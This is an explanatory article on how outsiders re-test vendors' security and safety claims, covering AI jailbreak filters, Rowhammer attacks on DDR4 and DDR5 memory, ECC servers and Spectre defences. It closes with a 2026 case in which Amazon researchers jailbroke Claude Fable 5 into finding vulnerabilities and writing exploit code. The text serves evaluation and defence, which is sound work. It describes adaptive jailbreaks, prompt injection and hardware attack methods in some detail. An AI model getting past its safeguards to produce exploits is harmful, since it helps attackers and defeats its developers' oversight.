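# Independent Re-measurement of the Claimed Security and Safety of Deployed Systems

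## What it means to re-measure a claimed protection

Independent re-measurement is a new empirical test of a claimed property by someone other than the party that made the claim. Outsiders have re-measured memory chips sold as tamper-resistant, diesel cars sold as clean and, more recently, AI models whose developers said the models would refuse dangerous requests. In each case the vendor had already run its own tests. The outsiders obtained the product, devised a new test and compared the result with the claim.

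In a hypothetical example, a company sells a filter that sits in front of a chatbot and advertises that it "blocks 99% of attacks". The company got this figure honestly, by sending 1,000 attacks through the filter, which stopped 990.

### The AI product and its safeguards

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns patterns from a very large body of text and generates replies to what a user types. Developers add countermeasures, usually called safeguards in AI products, that are meant to stop known kinds of attack or harm. They can train the model further to decline certain requests, or they can add safeguards around it, such as a classifier. A classifier is a smaller model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. The invented filter is a classifier.

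Such a product faces two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user finds an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should block. In prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and an AI system that reads them acts against its user's wishes. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), traces many such weaknesses to the fact that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text supplied as data can work as a command. (NIST calls instructions in outside material "indirect prompt injection" and also uses "prompt injection" for a user overriding the developer's instructions.) A customer who reads "99% of attacks" cannot tell which of these attacks the company counted.

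### Two weaker checks

The easiest way to check the advertisement is to read the company's documentation. A careful reader may learn where the 1,000 attacks came from and notice that a whole category is missing, but has measured nothing. The "system card" that an AI company publishes with a new model can also give few details of how the company reached its results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Regulators have relied on vendors' figures too. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the US Food and Drug Administration as largely deferring to company benchmarks, on limited and retrospective data, when it assessed medical devices that use AI.

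Repeating the vendor's own test is better. If an outsider sends the same 1,000 attacks through the filter and counts the same 990 blocks, this shows that the vendor counted correctly and that the filter on sale behaves like the one it tested. But the vendor still chose the attacks, and if it chose badly, the repeated test has the same flaw.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, argues for this reason that auditors should be able to define their own metrics and criteria, as well as validate the approaches a company has already selected. It separates verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system's properties. Re-measurement combines the two by testing a specific claim with a measurement that the claimant did not design.

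### Who runs the test

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, distinguishes three kinds of testing by the tester's relationship to the vendor. In first-party testing, the vendor tests its own product. In contracted second-party testing, the vendor hires an outside firm. In independent third-party testing, an organisation with no contract with the vendor does the testing. At a 2024 workshop, Rumman Chowdhury of the organisation Humane Intelligence described first-party testing as the standard practice in AI, where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to the technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker.

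Other writers draw the lines between first, second and third parties differently, which causes confusion. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, a second party is someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a purchaser or a consumer organisation, and a consultant who works under the vendor's control is a first party. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) extends "second-party" to another team inside the same company. So a laboratory that the filter company hires and controls would be a first party under the ISO/IEC vocabulary and a second party under another, and some people would call it a third party because it has a different name.

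It is safer to ignore the label and ask who paid, who chose the attacks, and who could have stopped publication. Raji and colleagues make much the same recommendation, citing the recruitment-software company HireVue, which hired a consultancy to audit its product. HireVue controlled publication, and this led to conflicting accounts of what the audit had found. But Brundage and colleagues point out that assessors without a conflict of interest often lack the access they need to assess the risk properly.

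### Safety properties and security properties

A claim that a system "blocks 99% of attacks" could describe either its safety or its security. Safety concerns how often harm occurs in ordinary use, while security concerns whether a determined attacker can cause it. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) illustrates the difference with a message from Alice to Bob, which random noise may corrupt or an intelligent adversary may deliberately alter. Knowing the average noise level helps a good deal in estimating the risk of random corruption, but tells us almost nothing about the risk of deliberate alteration.

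The mathematics is short. For any input x, let h(x) be 1 if the harmful request gets through and 0 if the filter stops it. Then:

- the safety figure is the average of h(x) over the inputs that ordinary use produces;
- the security figure is the maximum of h(x) over all the inputs that the attacker is able to produce.

A protection with an average failure rate of 0.01 can still fail every time in one particular case, and one such gap is enough for an attacker who can find it. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes this contrast as the difference between minimising expected loss and minimising the worst loss that an adversary can inflict. Its example is a fault that would occur by accident once in a million times, but that an attacker who controls the route to it can trigger every time.

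Suppose that in one month 100,000 people each send the filter one harmful request and give up if the request is blocked. If the filter stops 99% of them, about 1,000 get through. A filter that let through 500 would be a real improvement, and the average block rate is the right way to measure it.

Suppose instead that one person keeps trying, and that each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success. Then 69 attempts would give even odds of at least one success, and 230 would give about 90%. Even these figures overstate the filter's protection, because real attempts are not independent. The attacker learns from each refusal and reuses whatever works. After the first success, the filter may block almost none of this person's requests, while the advertised average barely changes.

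Published figures show the same gap. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, recorded falling success rates for prompt injection. Yet Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts attackers' success rate at about 50% when they get ten attempts. If those attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time, and a vendor could truthfully advertise the same product as blocking 93% of attacks. This conversion is rough, since real attempts build on one another.

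A security measurement therefore has to take account of the attacker's effort. In the 1990s, two researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden tried to measure that effort directly. They set students to break into a computer system and recorded how long the breaches took, according to a *Conference Report* on a 1996 meeting on computer assurance. The times appeared to follow an exponential distribution with an expected value of four hours, which would leave about 37% of attempts still unsuccessful after four hours and about 14% after eight. The result applies to students, and a professional might well have been quicker. Still, it gives a buyer some idea of how much effort an attacker would need, which a percentage of blocked attacks does not.

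People disagree about how much a broken safeguard matters. Critics of jailbreak research argue that when a jailbroken model explains how to build a bomb, the answer is often naive and impractical, so nobody is in more danger than before. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is worth protecting in itself, and that studying its failure now is preparation for models whose answers would be dangerous. These positions are compatible, since the first is about present harm and the second is about whether the mechanism works. A safeguard that fails against attackers may also still prevent a lot of accidental harm, as Qi and colleagues say, so defeating it does not show that it is useless.

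### What a success proves and what a failure proves

If the advertisement had read "immune to attack", one reproducible attack would refute it, but no number of failed attacks could establish it. Herley (2016) explains why in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*. Calling a system secure makes a claim about the future and about every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet. A year without a break-in is consistent with both a secure system and a weak one that nobody has broken so far.

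Failed attacks still give evidence about how often such attacks can succeed. If attacks of a certain kind got through the filter 1% of the time, 300 independent attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time. After 300 such failures, a tester can therefore reasonably think that the true rate is below 1% (statisticians express this as a confidence bound). This limit applies only to attacks like the 300 that the tester sent, not to a different method or an attacker with more skill and patience.

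The 99% claim is harder to refute than a claim of immunity because it allows for one success in a hundred, so a single jailbreak doesn't disprove it. A success rate well above 1% across many attacks would undermine it, as would one method that works nearly every time. If 95 of 100 requests get through with the same trick, the 99% figure does not describe how well the system holds up against people who know that trick. The company might answer that the figure only ever referred to its own list of attacks, and for that list it would still be correct.

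The company could try to avoid this problem by promising that its product meets certain stated goals instead of calling it "secure". An outsider can observe whether the product meets those goals. Herley accepts this, but notes that an attacker may "step outside" the model and use an attack that the goals don't cover. Formal proofs have the same limit, since they rest on assumptions about what an attacker cannot do.

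Herley's argument also implies that if no observation can show that a system is secure, then no observation can refute someone who calls it insecure or insists that it needs one more countermeasure. He mentions that he used a password of six lower-case letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, which does not show whether the password was secure. A tester who breaks the filter has shown that it failed against this attack, but the break alone does not settle whether customers should buy a more expensive filter.

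### How an honest figure can mislead

The company in the example did not lie, and its customers may still get far less than 99%.

A vendor's test may have used weak attacks. Engineers often test with existing attacks, which were not designed against the particular filter being tested. An adaptive attack, which is tuned to the countermeasure under test, can do much better, and in academic work a single one is often enough to discredit a proposed AI defence. Hardware makers have had the same problem with Rowhammer, a fault in which repeated access to one row of a memory chip corrupts neighbouring rows. Sometimes the vendor's test involves no attacker at all. *Biological Complexity and Cryptographic Secrecy* reviewed 12 studies that proposed encryption keys derived from biological material. Of the 24 security claims it coded, 10 had only partial support and 14 had none. In several cases the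 designers offered success in randomness tests as evidence of strength, although an attacker may be able to reproduce a key that looks perfectly random.

The sample may also have been favourable. Suppose 900 of the company's 1,000 attacks were crude and the filter stopped them all, while the other 100 were skilful and it stopped 90. It stopped 990 in total, so the 99% figure is correct, but it missed one skilful attack in ten, and a serious attacker has no reason to send crude ones. Model vendors also collect examples of forbidden requests and train their safeguards on them, so a test that draws on the same collection will overstate the protection. Independent testers make sampling mistakes too. For years, according to Raji and colleagues, NIST's regular tests of face recognition did not measure differences between demographic groups, so NIST missed that the systems were up to 100 times more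 likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

The published figure may also be out of date. The company may have loosened the filter after customers complained that it blocked harmless requests, and left the old figure on its website. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". Even on a single day, one product name can cover many systems, and a figure for one may not hold for another. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a design for reporting flaws in AI systems, gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and reaches users through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products.

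The figure can also become outdated while the product stays the same, because attackers learn. Longpre and colleagues note that people post many jailbreaks on social media, and that some flaws affect many AI systems at once. A novice may now need only a minute to copy a jailbreak that took an expert weeks to find.

An outsider's measurement can suffer from any of these errors too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure that test results mean much outside the test settings. Re-measurement is still useful because someone who tests at a later date, with different attacks and a different sample, is unlikely to repeat all of the vendor's mistakes.

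To re-measure a claimed protection, a tester first writes the claim down in a form that a test could contradict. The tester then gets access to the product without giving the vendor control over the findings, and checks that the system under test is the one people use. Next, the tester chooses attacks strong enough to test the defence, runs them and counts the results. Finally, the tester decides when to test again and with what, and reports.

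## Memory chips and processors whose protections failed under outside tests

Memory makers have sold chips as free of the Rowhammer fault. Outside researchers have tested such chips across two generations of the technology. The chips passed the first test, which used the attacks known at the time, but failed a series of later tests by people who had figured out how the protection worked.

### How Rowhammer works

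A computer's main memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell. The cells sit in rows, and the computer has to activate a whole row to read or write anything in it. The charge leaks away over time, so the memory controller, which manages traffic between processor and memory, regularly sends the chip refresh commands to restore the charge. In DDR4, the generation of memory that most of these tests concern, the controller sends a command every 7.8 microseconds, and together the commands refresh every row within 64 milliseconds.

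Activating a row also makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak charge faster. In ordinary use, the next refresh restores the charge before any data is lost. But if a program activates one row tens of thousands of times within those 64 milliseconds, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose enough charge to flip its bit. Researchers call the repeatedly activated rows aggressors and their neighbours victims. The best-known attack, "double-sided" hammering, uses one aggressor on each side of a victim.

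The attacker does not need permission to access the victim row, which may belong to the operating system or to another customer on the same cloud server. If the row holds the tables that set which memory each program may use, changing a single bit can give the attacker control of the machine.

### A tracker with a few slots

The simplest countermeasure is to refresh every row more often, but this uses more energy and delays access to data, and researchers had flipped bits on older memory even at twice the normal refresh rate. Memory makers chose a more selective mechanism called target row refresh (TRR), in which the chip tracks which rows the computer activates heavily and refreshes their neighbours ahead of schedule.

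The tracker has only a few slots because a full record of activity in tens of thousands of rows would take up too much space. The extra refreshes must fit into the short pause that the memory standard allows for an ordinary refresh command.

A tracker with four slots can hold both aggressor rows in a double-sided attack, so the chip refreshes all their neighbours. If the attacker hammers five rows, the tracker may have no slot for one of them, and that row's neighbours keep losing charge. A tester who tries only one or two aggressors will see the protection work every time.

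An attacker who hammers more rows can activate each one fewer times, because the total number of activations is fixed. *TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) calculates the limit. Two activations in the same part of a chip must be about 45 nanoseconds apart, which allows about 1.4 million in 64 milliseconds. If each hammered row needs 50,000 activations, an attacker can hammer at most 28 rows. DDR3, the previous generation, needed about 139,000 per row, which would limit the attacker to ten. DDR4's smaller, weaker cells had made attacks that hammer many rows feasible.

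### Forty-two modules and two tests

Each memory module, the removable board that carries the chips, has a small read-only chip on which the vendor records how many activations a row can withstand. The value can be a number, "untested" or "unlimited", and "unlimited" amounts to a claim that the module is free of Rowhammer. Frigo and colleagues acquired 42 recent DDR4 modules from the three largest makers, Samsung, Micron and SK Hynix, and 40 of them were marked "unlimited".

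The researchers first ran the standard attack patterns, including the same test programs as earlier studies, and saw no bit flips on any of the 42 memory modules. If they had stopped there, they would have reported that the vendors' claim was correct.

They then studied the protection itself. An ordinary processor reorders memory requests, which hides what the chip is doing, so they replaced the memory controller with a programmable one that could send individual commands. On one module they switched refresh off, which also disabled the protection, and bits flipped after 25,000 activations of each of two aggressor rows. When they put refresh commands back, one command between bursts of hammering cut the flips in one run from 2,866 to one, and two commands cut them to zero. The chip was evidently refreshing a victim row as an extra step each time it received an ordinary refresh command.

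When the researchers hammered more rows, refresh commands after the fourth gave no further protection, and bits still flipped. The tracker could therefore hold only four rows. The researchers then restored the normal refresh schedule and hammered five rows, and the protection failed. A module from another vendor appeared to track six rows, and its protection failed when they hammered seven.

These experiments used laboratory equipment that an attacker wouldn't have. To test the modules in an ordinary desktop computer, the team wrote a fuzzer, a program that tries large numbers of randomly generated inputs. It varied the number and positions of the aggressors and ran for more than six hours on each module. It found patterns that flipped bits on 13 of the 42 modules: seven of 16 from one vendor, four of 12 from another and two of 14 from the third. The most effective patterns used between three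 and 19 aggressors. Three of the 13 modules still failed when the researchers doubled the refresh rate.

Modules from all three vendors failed, but the evidence against the third vendor was weaker. Eleven of the failed modules carried the value "unlimited", which the test directly contradicted. The third vendor's two failed modules were the only modules marked "untested", and none of its 12 "unlimited" modules flipped a bit.

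The test also did not show that the other 29 modules were safe. Frigo and colleagues warn that their search was not exhaustive and that more time or a better strategy might reveal patterns for these modules too. VUSec, the Amsterdam research group behind much of the work, gave the same answer to readers who asked which module was safe to buy.

### Seeing the hidden refreshes

Researchers needed a way to see what TRR was doing to find out whether the remaining modules were secure or merely resistant to one search method. In *Uncovering In-DRAM RowHammer Protection Mechanisms*, Hassan, Tuğrul and colleagues (2021) used the ordinary leakage of memory cells to do this, with a method called U-TRR. An unrefreshed row loses data after a certain time, known as its retention time, so a row that keeps its data for longer must have been refreshed.

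The method starts with a search for rows whose retention time is stable, which the researchers checked a thousand times per row. The experiment then runs as follows:

1. Write known data to the chosen row, with regular refresh switched off, and wait for half its retention time.
2. Hammer nearby rows, then send a small number of refresh commands, so that TRR has a chance to act.
3. Wait for the other half of the retention time and read the row.

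The data stays intact if TRR refreshed this row and decays if it did not. By repeating this test with different patterns, the researchers learned which rows each tracker detected and when the chip acted on them. They could then design patterns that steered the extra refreshes away from the real victim rows.

U-TRR tested 45 DDR4 modules from three vendors, made between 2016 and 2020, and flipped bits in all of them. In the worst-affected modules, over 99.9% of rows were vulnerable. The tests relied on a programmable memory controller, so the results describe the protection inside the chip, not the risk to a desktop computer.

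*BLACKSMITH*, by Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues, closed that gap with a fuzzer that varies how often, when and for how long the attack hits each aggressor row. Every earlier published pattern had hit all its aggressor rows equally often, which maximizes activations but creates a regularity that the existing trackers depended on. Blacksmith's uneven patterns flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 devices tested, in a production setting. The modules came from all three major vendors, according to SecurityWeek. The Hacker News (2021) reported the result in November 2021, about 20 months after TRRespass became public.

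The failure rate rose from 0 of 42 with the old patterns to 13 of 42 with many aggressors, and then to 45 of 45 and 40 of 40. The last two figures come from different samples, so they do not show that the 29 surviving modules would have failed. But the modules came from the same makers and largely the same years, so a better attack is a likelier explanation for the jump than a sudden decline in quality. The first large study of Rowhammer had found about 85% of DDR3 modules vulnerable. The protected generation appeared much safer in TRRespass's tests, but no safer in Blacksmith's. A poster on the same work, *BLACKSMITH*, concludes that after almost a decade "we are perhaps in a worse situation than when Rowhammer was first discovered". Defences for machine-learning models have gone through a similar sequence.

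### DDR5

Manufacturers improved the protection in the next generation, DDR5. Jattke (2025), in *System-level Evaluation of Advanced Rowhammer Attacks on Deployed Mitigations*, measured two DDR5 devices and found their cells about as vulnerable as those of DDR4, although many people had expected them to be more vulnerable. None of the three Intel and AMD processors he tested used refresh management, a new optional feature in which the memory controller and the chip work together against Rowhammer.

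Such gaps between documented and deployed defences had appeared before. Researchers often cited an Intel defence that ran in the memory controller. Frigo and colleagues looked for it by overwriting the activation limit stored on a memory module and checking whether the controller's behaviour changed. They found the defence in an older server processor but in none of the four consumer processors they tested.

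DDR5 therefore still depended heavily on the tracker inside the chip, but that tracker had become much better. *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026) found that it had considerably fewer blind spots than DDR4 trackers, and that these were spread over many refresh intervals. To exploit them, an attack has to stay synchronized with thousands of refresh commands, which existing techniques could not do. The Phoenix attack detects when it has missed a refresh command and corrects its timing as it runs.

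The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reports that researchers used a RowHammer attack to flip bits on all 15 DDR5 devices they tested. They also used the flips to gain root access (full administrative control) on a production computer with default settings, in as little as 109 seconds. The chips' built-in error correction did not stop the attack.

All 15 modules came from SK Hynix and dated from 2021 to 2024, so the result doesn't establish whether DDR5 from Samsung or Micron has the same weakness. Earlier work had flipped bits on some Samsung DDR5 modules but had not studied them systematically. The exploits were less reliable than the headline time suggests. Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities* reports success rates of 73% and 33% for two of them, and one run that took 5 minutes and 19 seconds.

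The Hacker News reports that tripling the refresh rate stopped the bit flips. Owners cannot update the chips, but they can make this change now. The result shows only that one attack method failed, and Frigo and colleagues' experience with doubled refresh is a reason to retest the remedy when attacks improve.

### Servers and graphics cards

Server memory has another layer of protection, error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. A typical scheme repairs one wrong bit in a word and detects two. Hassan and colleagues had produced up to seven flips in a single eight-byte word, more than such a scheme can handle, but nobody had yet successfully attacked a DDR4 server with ECC switched on.

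*ECC.fail* (Kamadan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated Rowhammer attacks on Intel servers with error-correcting (ECC) memory. The team, from Georgia Tech, Michigan, Purdue and Ruhr University Bochum, tested 30 SK Hynix server modules made between 2017 and 2022. All 30 had bit flips when tested with a programmable controller, and 24 also had them in a real server with ECC disabled. The other six were all made in 2020 or 2021, but a module from 2022 failed in the server, so buyers can't rely on a newer manufacturing date alone.

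The researchers then recorded traffic on the memory bus to work out which code Intel's processors used. They found that four flips in the right places could pass unnoticed, and that two were often enough to make the hardware "correct" a word to the wrong value. An attacker had to produce one of these patterns, because an error that is detected but can't be corrected crashes the server. With ECC on and the default settings, the team found usable flips within about two and a half hours without causing a crash. They used the flips to corrupt a stored cryptographic key, and the server then accepted messages that the key's real owner had not signed.

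Graphics cards, which run most AI models, have also proved vulnerable. In 2025 a University of Toronto team published GPUHammer, an attack that flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia A6000 card. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction. That should make an attack harder, but the Intel result is a reason to test error correction on the Nvidia card too, which may use a different error-correcting code.

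### Counting every row

Marazzi and colleagues say future memory must have a more principled defence, such as a counter for every row. The DDR5 standard now includes this feature, called per-row activation counting. A chip with a counter for each row has no small table to overflow, and an attacker gains nothing by spreading activations over many aggressor rows or varying their rhythm.

This is a better argument than vendors could offer for TRR, since outsiders can examine the principle without opening a chip. Testers still need to check that the threshold at which the chip acts is low enough for its weakest cells, that the extra refreshes arrive in time, and that the processor supports the feature. Jattke's finding about refresh management shows that a standard can contain a defence that the computers on sale do not use.

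### Processor defences against Spectre

To save time, a processor predicts where a program will jump next and starts running the code there before the prediction can be checked. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but the work leaves traces in the cache, a small fast memory. In the Spectre attacks, published in 2018, an attacker trains the predictor so that another program, or the operating system, briefly processes secret data in a way that leaves a trace the attacker can read.

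Retpoline, a widely used software defence, replaced the vulnerable kind of jump with return instructions, which programs normally use to go back to the code that called a function. Engineers thought returns would be much harder for attackers to steer. Retbleed, published in 2022 by Johannes Wikner and Kaveh Razavi of ETH Zürich, steered returns on certain AMD and Intel processors and read the operating system's memory.

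Another defence is a barrier that should erase old predictions when the processor switches from one program to another. In Post-Barrier Spectre (2024), Wikner and Razavi looked for predictions that survived it. On some Intel processors, a fault in the microcode, the processor's internal software, left return predictions in place. Linux also applied the barrier incorrectly on AMD processors. Testing only one maker's chips would have missed one of the two faults.

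Newer Intel processors use hardware to separate the operating system's branch predictions from those of ordinary programs. Branch Privilege Injection (2025), by Sandro Rüegge, Wikner and Razavi, attacked this separation by exploiting a short delay in the predictor's updates. If the processor switches to the operating system while an update is pending, it can record an ordinary program's prediction as the operating system's.

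These failures resemble those of TRR: each defence blocked a known attack, and the next test revealed a similar one. But processor makers can often fix the flaws that tests reveal. Intel, for example, issued new microcode after Branch Privilege Injection. Jattke notes that a microcode update or the next processor can stop attacks of this kind, whereas Rowhammer exploits the physics of the memory cell. The owner of a faulty memory module usually has to accept the fault or replace the module.

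### Are the attacks practical?

A vendor can fairly object that a flipped bit does not by itself compromise a system. The attacker must already be running code on the machine, find out which cells in the module are weak, and then get something valuable stored in them. Some of the evidence supports this objection. Frigo and colleagues tried three known exploits on six modules and could not complete any of them on the two modules from one vendor, where their patterns had produced only a handful of flips. On another module, only one exploit worked, and it took three and a quarter hours to find a usable flip.

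On the most vulnerable module, however, the same step took 2.3 seconds. Attackers can also easily run code in the places where Rowhammer matters most. Cloud companies rent servers to strangers who run their own code on them, and earlier researchers had hammered older memory from JavaScript in a web browser. The practicality argument therefore holds for some modules and some users, but it cannot support a general claim that the product is free of Rowhammer. It has also become weaker over time, because the best published attack on DDR5 takes minutes.

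Intel instead told Kamadan and colleagues that their findings were out of scope. The motherboard maker ASRock said the same when the team reported that custom firmware could disable ECC on its boards. The results on the server are still evidence against relying on ECC to protect against Rowhammer, whether or not a company handles them as a security problem. Intel does have a point if it meant that error correction exists to deal with accidental faults, since ECC is mainly a safety measure, in the sense of the previous section, rather than a security one.

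### Does secrecy help?

Memory makers do not publish how TRR works or how rows are laid out inside the chip. *The Price of Secrecy*, by Saroiu, Wolman and Cojocar, reports that vendors keep the layout secret because they fear that competitors would learn their designs and that customers would use the details to argue that one maker's chips are better than another's. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which buys a great deal of memory, so they also have an interest in the dispute.

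Manufacturers' silence about how their memory chips arrange rows seems to do little to protect trade secrets, the first reason given for it. The researchers respond that competitors can already find the layout with a memory tester that costs several thousand dollars, which every large manufacturer can afford. *mFIT* (Cojocar, Loughlin and colleagues, 2021), by an overlapping team, describes a US$61 device that sits between the processor and a memory module and blocks refresh commands. The team used it to recover how server modules arrange their rows.

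On the second reason, Saroiu and colleagues say that customers are unlikely to choose chips by their layout, since there is no evidence that other technical data stored on modules decides purchases. This is less convincing, because customers might well compare vendors if they had a measure of resistance to Rowhammer. Researchers have sometimes withheld that comparison themselves. VUSec left vendors' names off its results because it believed all three were about equally vulnerable and thought its figures would unfairly penalise some of them.

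Secrecy also limits what customers can do for themselves. A memory controller could count activations and protect the victim rows, but it lacks the information about which rows are neighbours. One proposed compromise is a command that lets the controller identify an aggressor row and has the chip refresh the rows around it. Saroiu and colleagues show that an attacker could misuse this command. Refreshing a row activates it, so repeatedly refreshing the neighbours hammers the rows one step further out, and the controller can't count those activations.

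They calculate that if a chip's bits flip after 30,000 activations, an attacker can cause at most 166 uncounted ones within a refresh period, which is negligible. If bits flip after 1,000, the attacker can cause 4,980, nearly five times what is needed. In their tests of nine DDR4 modules, the first flip came after 25,000 to 33,000 activations of each aggressor in the oldest manufacturing process and after 6,000 to 13,000 in the newest. At those levels the uncounted activations alone would not flip a bit, so this argument against secrecy applies more to future chips than to the ones they measured.

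Secrecy, defended as a way to keep attackers out, did slow the researchers down. VUSec describes two years of work before TRRespass. Memory makers, unlike software companies, cannot repair products they have already sold, so the delay mostly meant that more vulnerable modules went into use. Saroiu and colleagues cite two papers in which JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, accepts that defences inside the chip cannot stop every form of Rowhammer. Some large buyers have begun to pay for their own measurements. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* describes new test platforms for DDR5, which Google and ETH Zürich used in the work on Phoenix.

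The table sets each claim beside the test that it survived and the change that defeated it.

| Claim | What the first test did | What the later test changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR4 modules are free of Rowhammer | Used known patterns with one or two aggressors; no flips on 42 modules | Attack pattern: up to 19 aggressors (Frigo and colleagues) | 13 of 42 modules flipped bits |
| TRR protects DDR4 | Searched at random for patterns with many aggressors; 29 of 42 modules held | Instrument and sample: data loss revealed hidden refreshes (Hassan and colleagues) | 45 of 45 modules flipped bits under a laboratory controller |
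| TRR protects DDR4 in ordinary use | Hit every aggressor equally often | Attack pattern and sample: uneven frequency and timing (Jattke and colleagues) | 40 of 40 devices flipped bits |
| Improved TRR protects DDR5 | Used patterns that lost step with the refresh commands | Attack pattern: corrected its own timing (Marazzi and colleagues) | 15 of 15 SK Hynix devices flipped bits |
| Error correction protects DDR4 servers | Flipped bits only with error correction off | Instrument and settings: recorded bus traffic, then attacked with error correction on (Kamadan and colleagues) | Usable flips on Intel servers without a crash |
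| Retpoline stops attackers steering predictions | Steered ordinary indirect jumps | Attack pattern: steered return instructions (Retbleed) | Leaks on certain AMD and Intel processors |
| A barrier erases old predictions | Relied on the barrier to clear them | Attack pattern: looked for predictions that survived (Post-Barrier Spectre) | Faults in Intel microcode and in Linux on AMD |
| Intel hardware separates predictions by privilege | Treated predictor updates as immediate | Attack pattern: switched privilege during an update (Branch Privilege Injection) | Separation failed; Intel issued new microcode |

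## Turning a protection claim into a test it could fail

When a memory maker marks a module "unlimited", a single flipped bit can refute the claim. AI developers usually promise something looser, such as "strong safeguards". If an outside tester then gets a forbidden answer out of the model, the developer may reply that it never promised to block that answer, or that the answer was harmless. To avoid this argument, the tester has to define the claim precisely before running any attacks.

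### The parts of a testable claim

The invented filter from the first section "blocks 99% of attacks". To turn that into something a test could contradict, the tester has to write down seven things:

- the property: whether the filter should stop jailbreaks, prompt injection or both, and for which kinds of harm;
- the deployed configuration and date: which version, with which settings, on which day;
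- the threat model: who the attacker is, what they know, what access they have and how much effort they can spend;
- success: what the attacker must obtain for an attempt to count, which could be any answer at all or only instructions that an expert finds to work;
- the gain: what a success gives the attacker that a search engine or another AI model would not;
- the tolerated rate: how many successes the vendor accepts, out of how many attempts;
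- the cost to harmless users: how many legitimate requests the filter may block.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, advises developers on threat models for cyberattacks. It says they should state which tools, skills and resources an attack requires, how capable the attacker is (from a novice to an advanced hacking group) and which weaknesses are in scope.

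The tolerated rate needs to be stated with a number of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, defines its figures for chemical and biological misuse as the chance of a break "within one attempt". In November 2026 it gave Google's Gemini 4 Neon a figure of 5.7% for chemical misuse. Someone who can make many attempts has a much better chance of success, but the reader at least knows that the figure covers only one.

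A protection claim should include the effect on harmless users, because a filter that blocks everything would stop every attack. In February 2025, Anthropic's researchers published a design called Constitutional Classifiers, which cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one version of its model Claude from 86% to 4.4%. According to Dark Reading's *'Constitutional Classifiers' Technique Mitigates GenAI Jailbreaks*, the researchers also reported that refusals rose by less than 1% and computing costs by nearly 24%. A customer can use these figures to judge whether the protection is worth the added refusals and expense.

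### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 a disagreement about what one of these claims meant took a major AI model off the market for 19 days.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was the public version, and its safeguards included classifiers that blocked it from answering risky cybersecurity requests. An older model handled those requests instead.

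According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company had claimed that its safeguards "greatly reduce the likelihood" of misuse. It had also said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private firms and its own staff had attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across a wide range of blocked requests. It had warned that narrower jailbreaks would exist and that somebody would probably find a universal one eventually.

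Researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the matter with US officials. On 12 June, the Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

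The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report "in over 99% of cases". Researchers at the Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after this change. Anthropic reports that they agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but this verdict includes no number or threshold that another tester could check.

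Most of these details come from Anthropic, which built the safeguards, reviewed Amazon's report, trained the fix and summarised CAISI's opinion. Its account therefore has the same conflict of interest that the first section described for vendors' own tests.

### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic accepted that Amazon had got past a safeguard. It denied that this broke any promise, since it had aimed only to make jailbreaks narrow or very expensive, and to catch successful ones through monitoring.

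Anthropic's best evidence concerns how much an attacker would gain. It gave the same task to other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. At least eight models could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had sold for months. An attacker using Amazon's technique would therefore have gained nothing they couldn't already get from models on sale.

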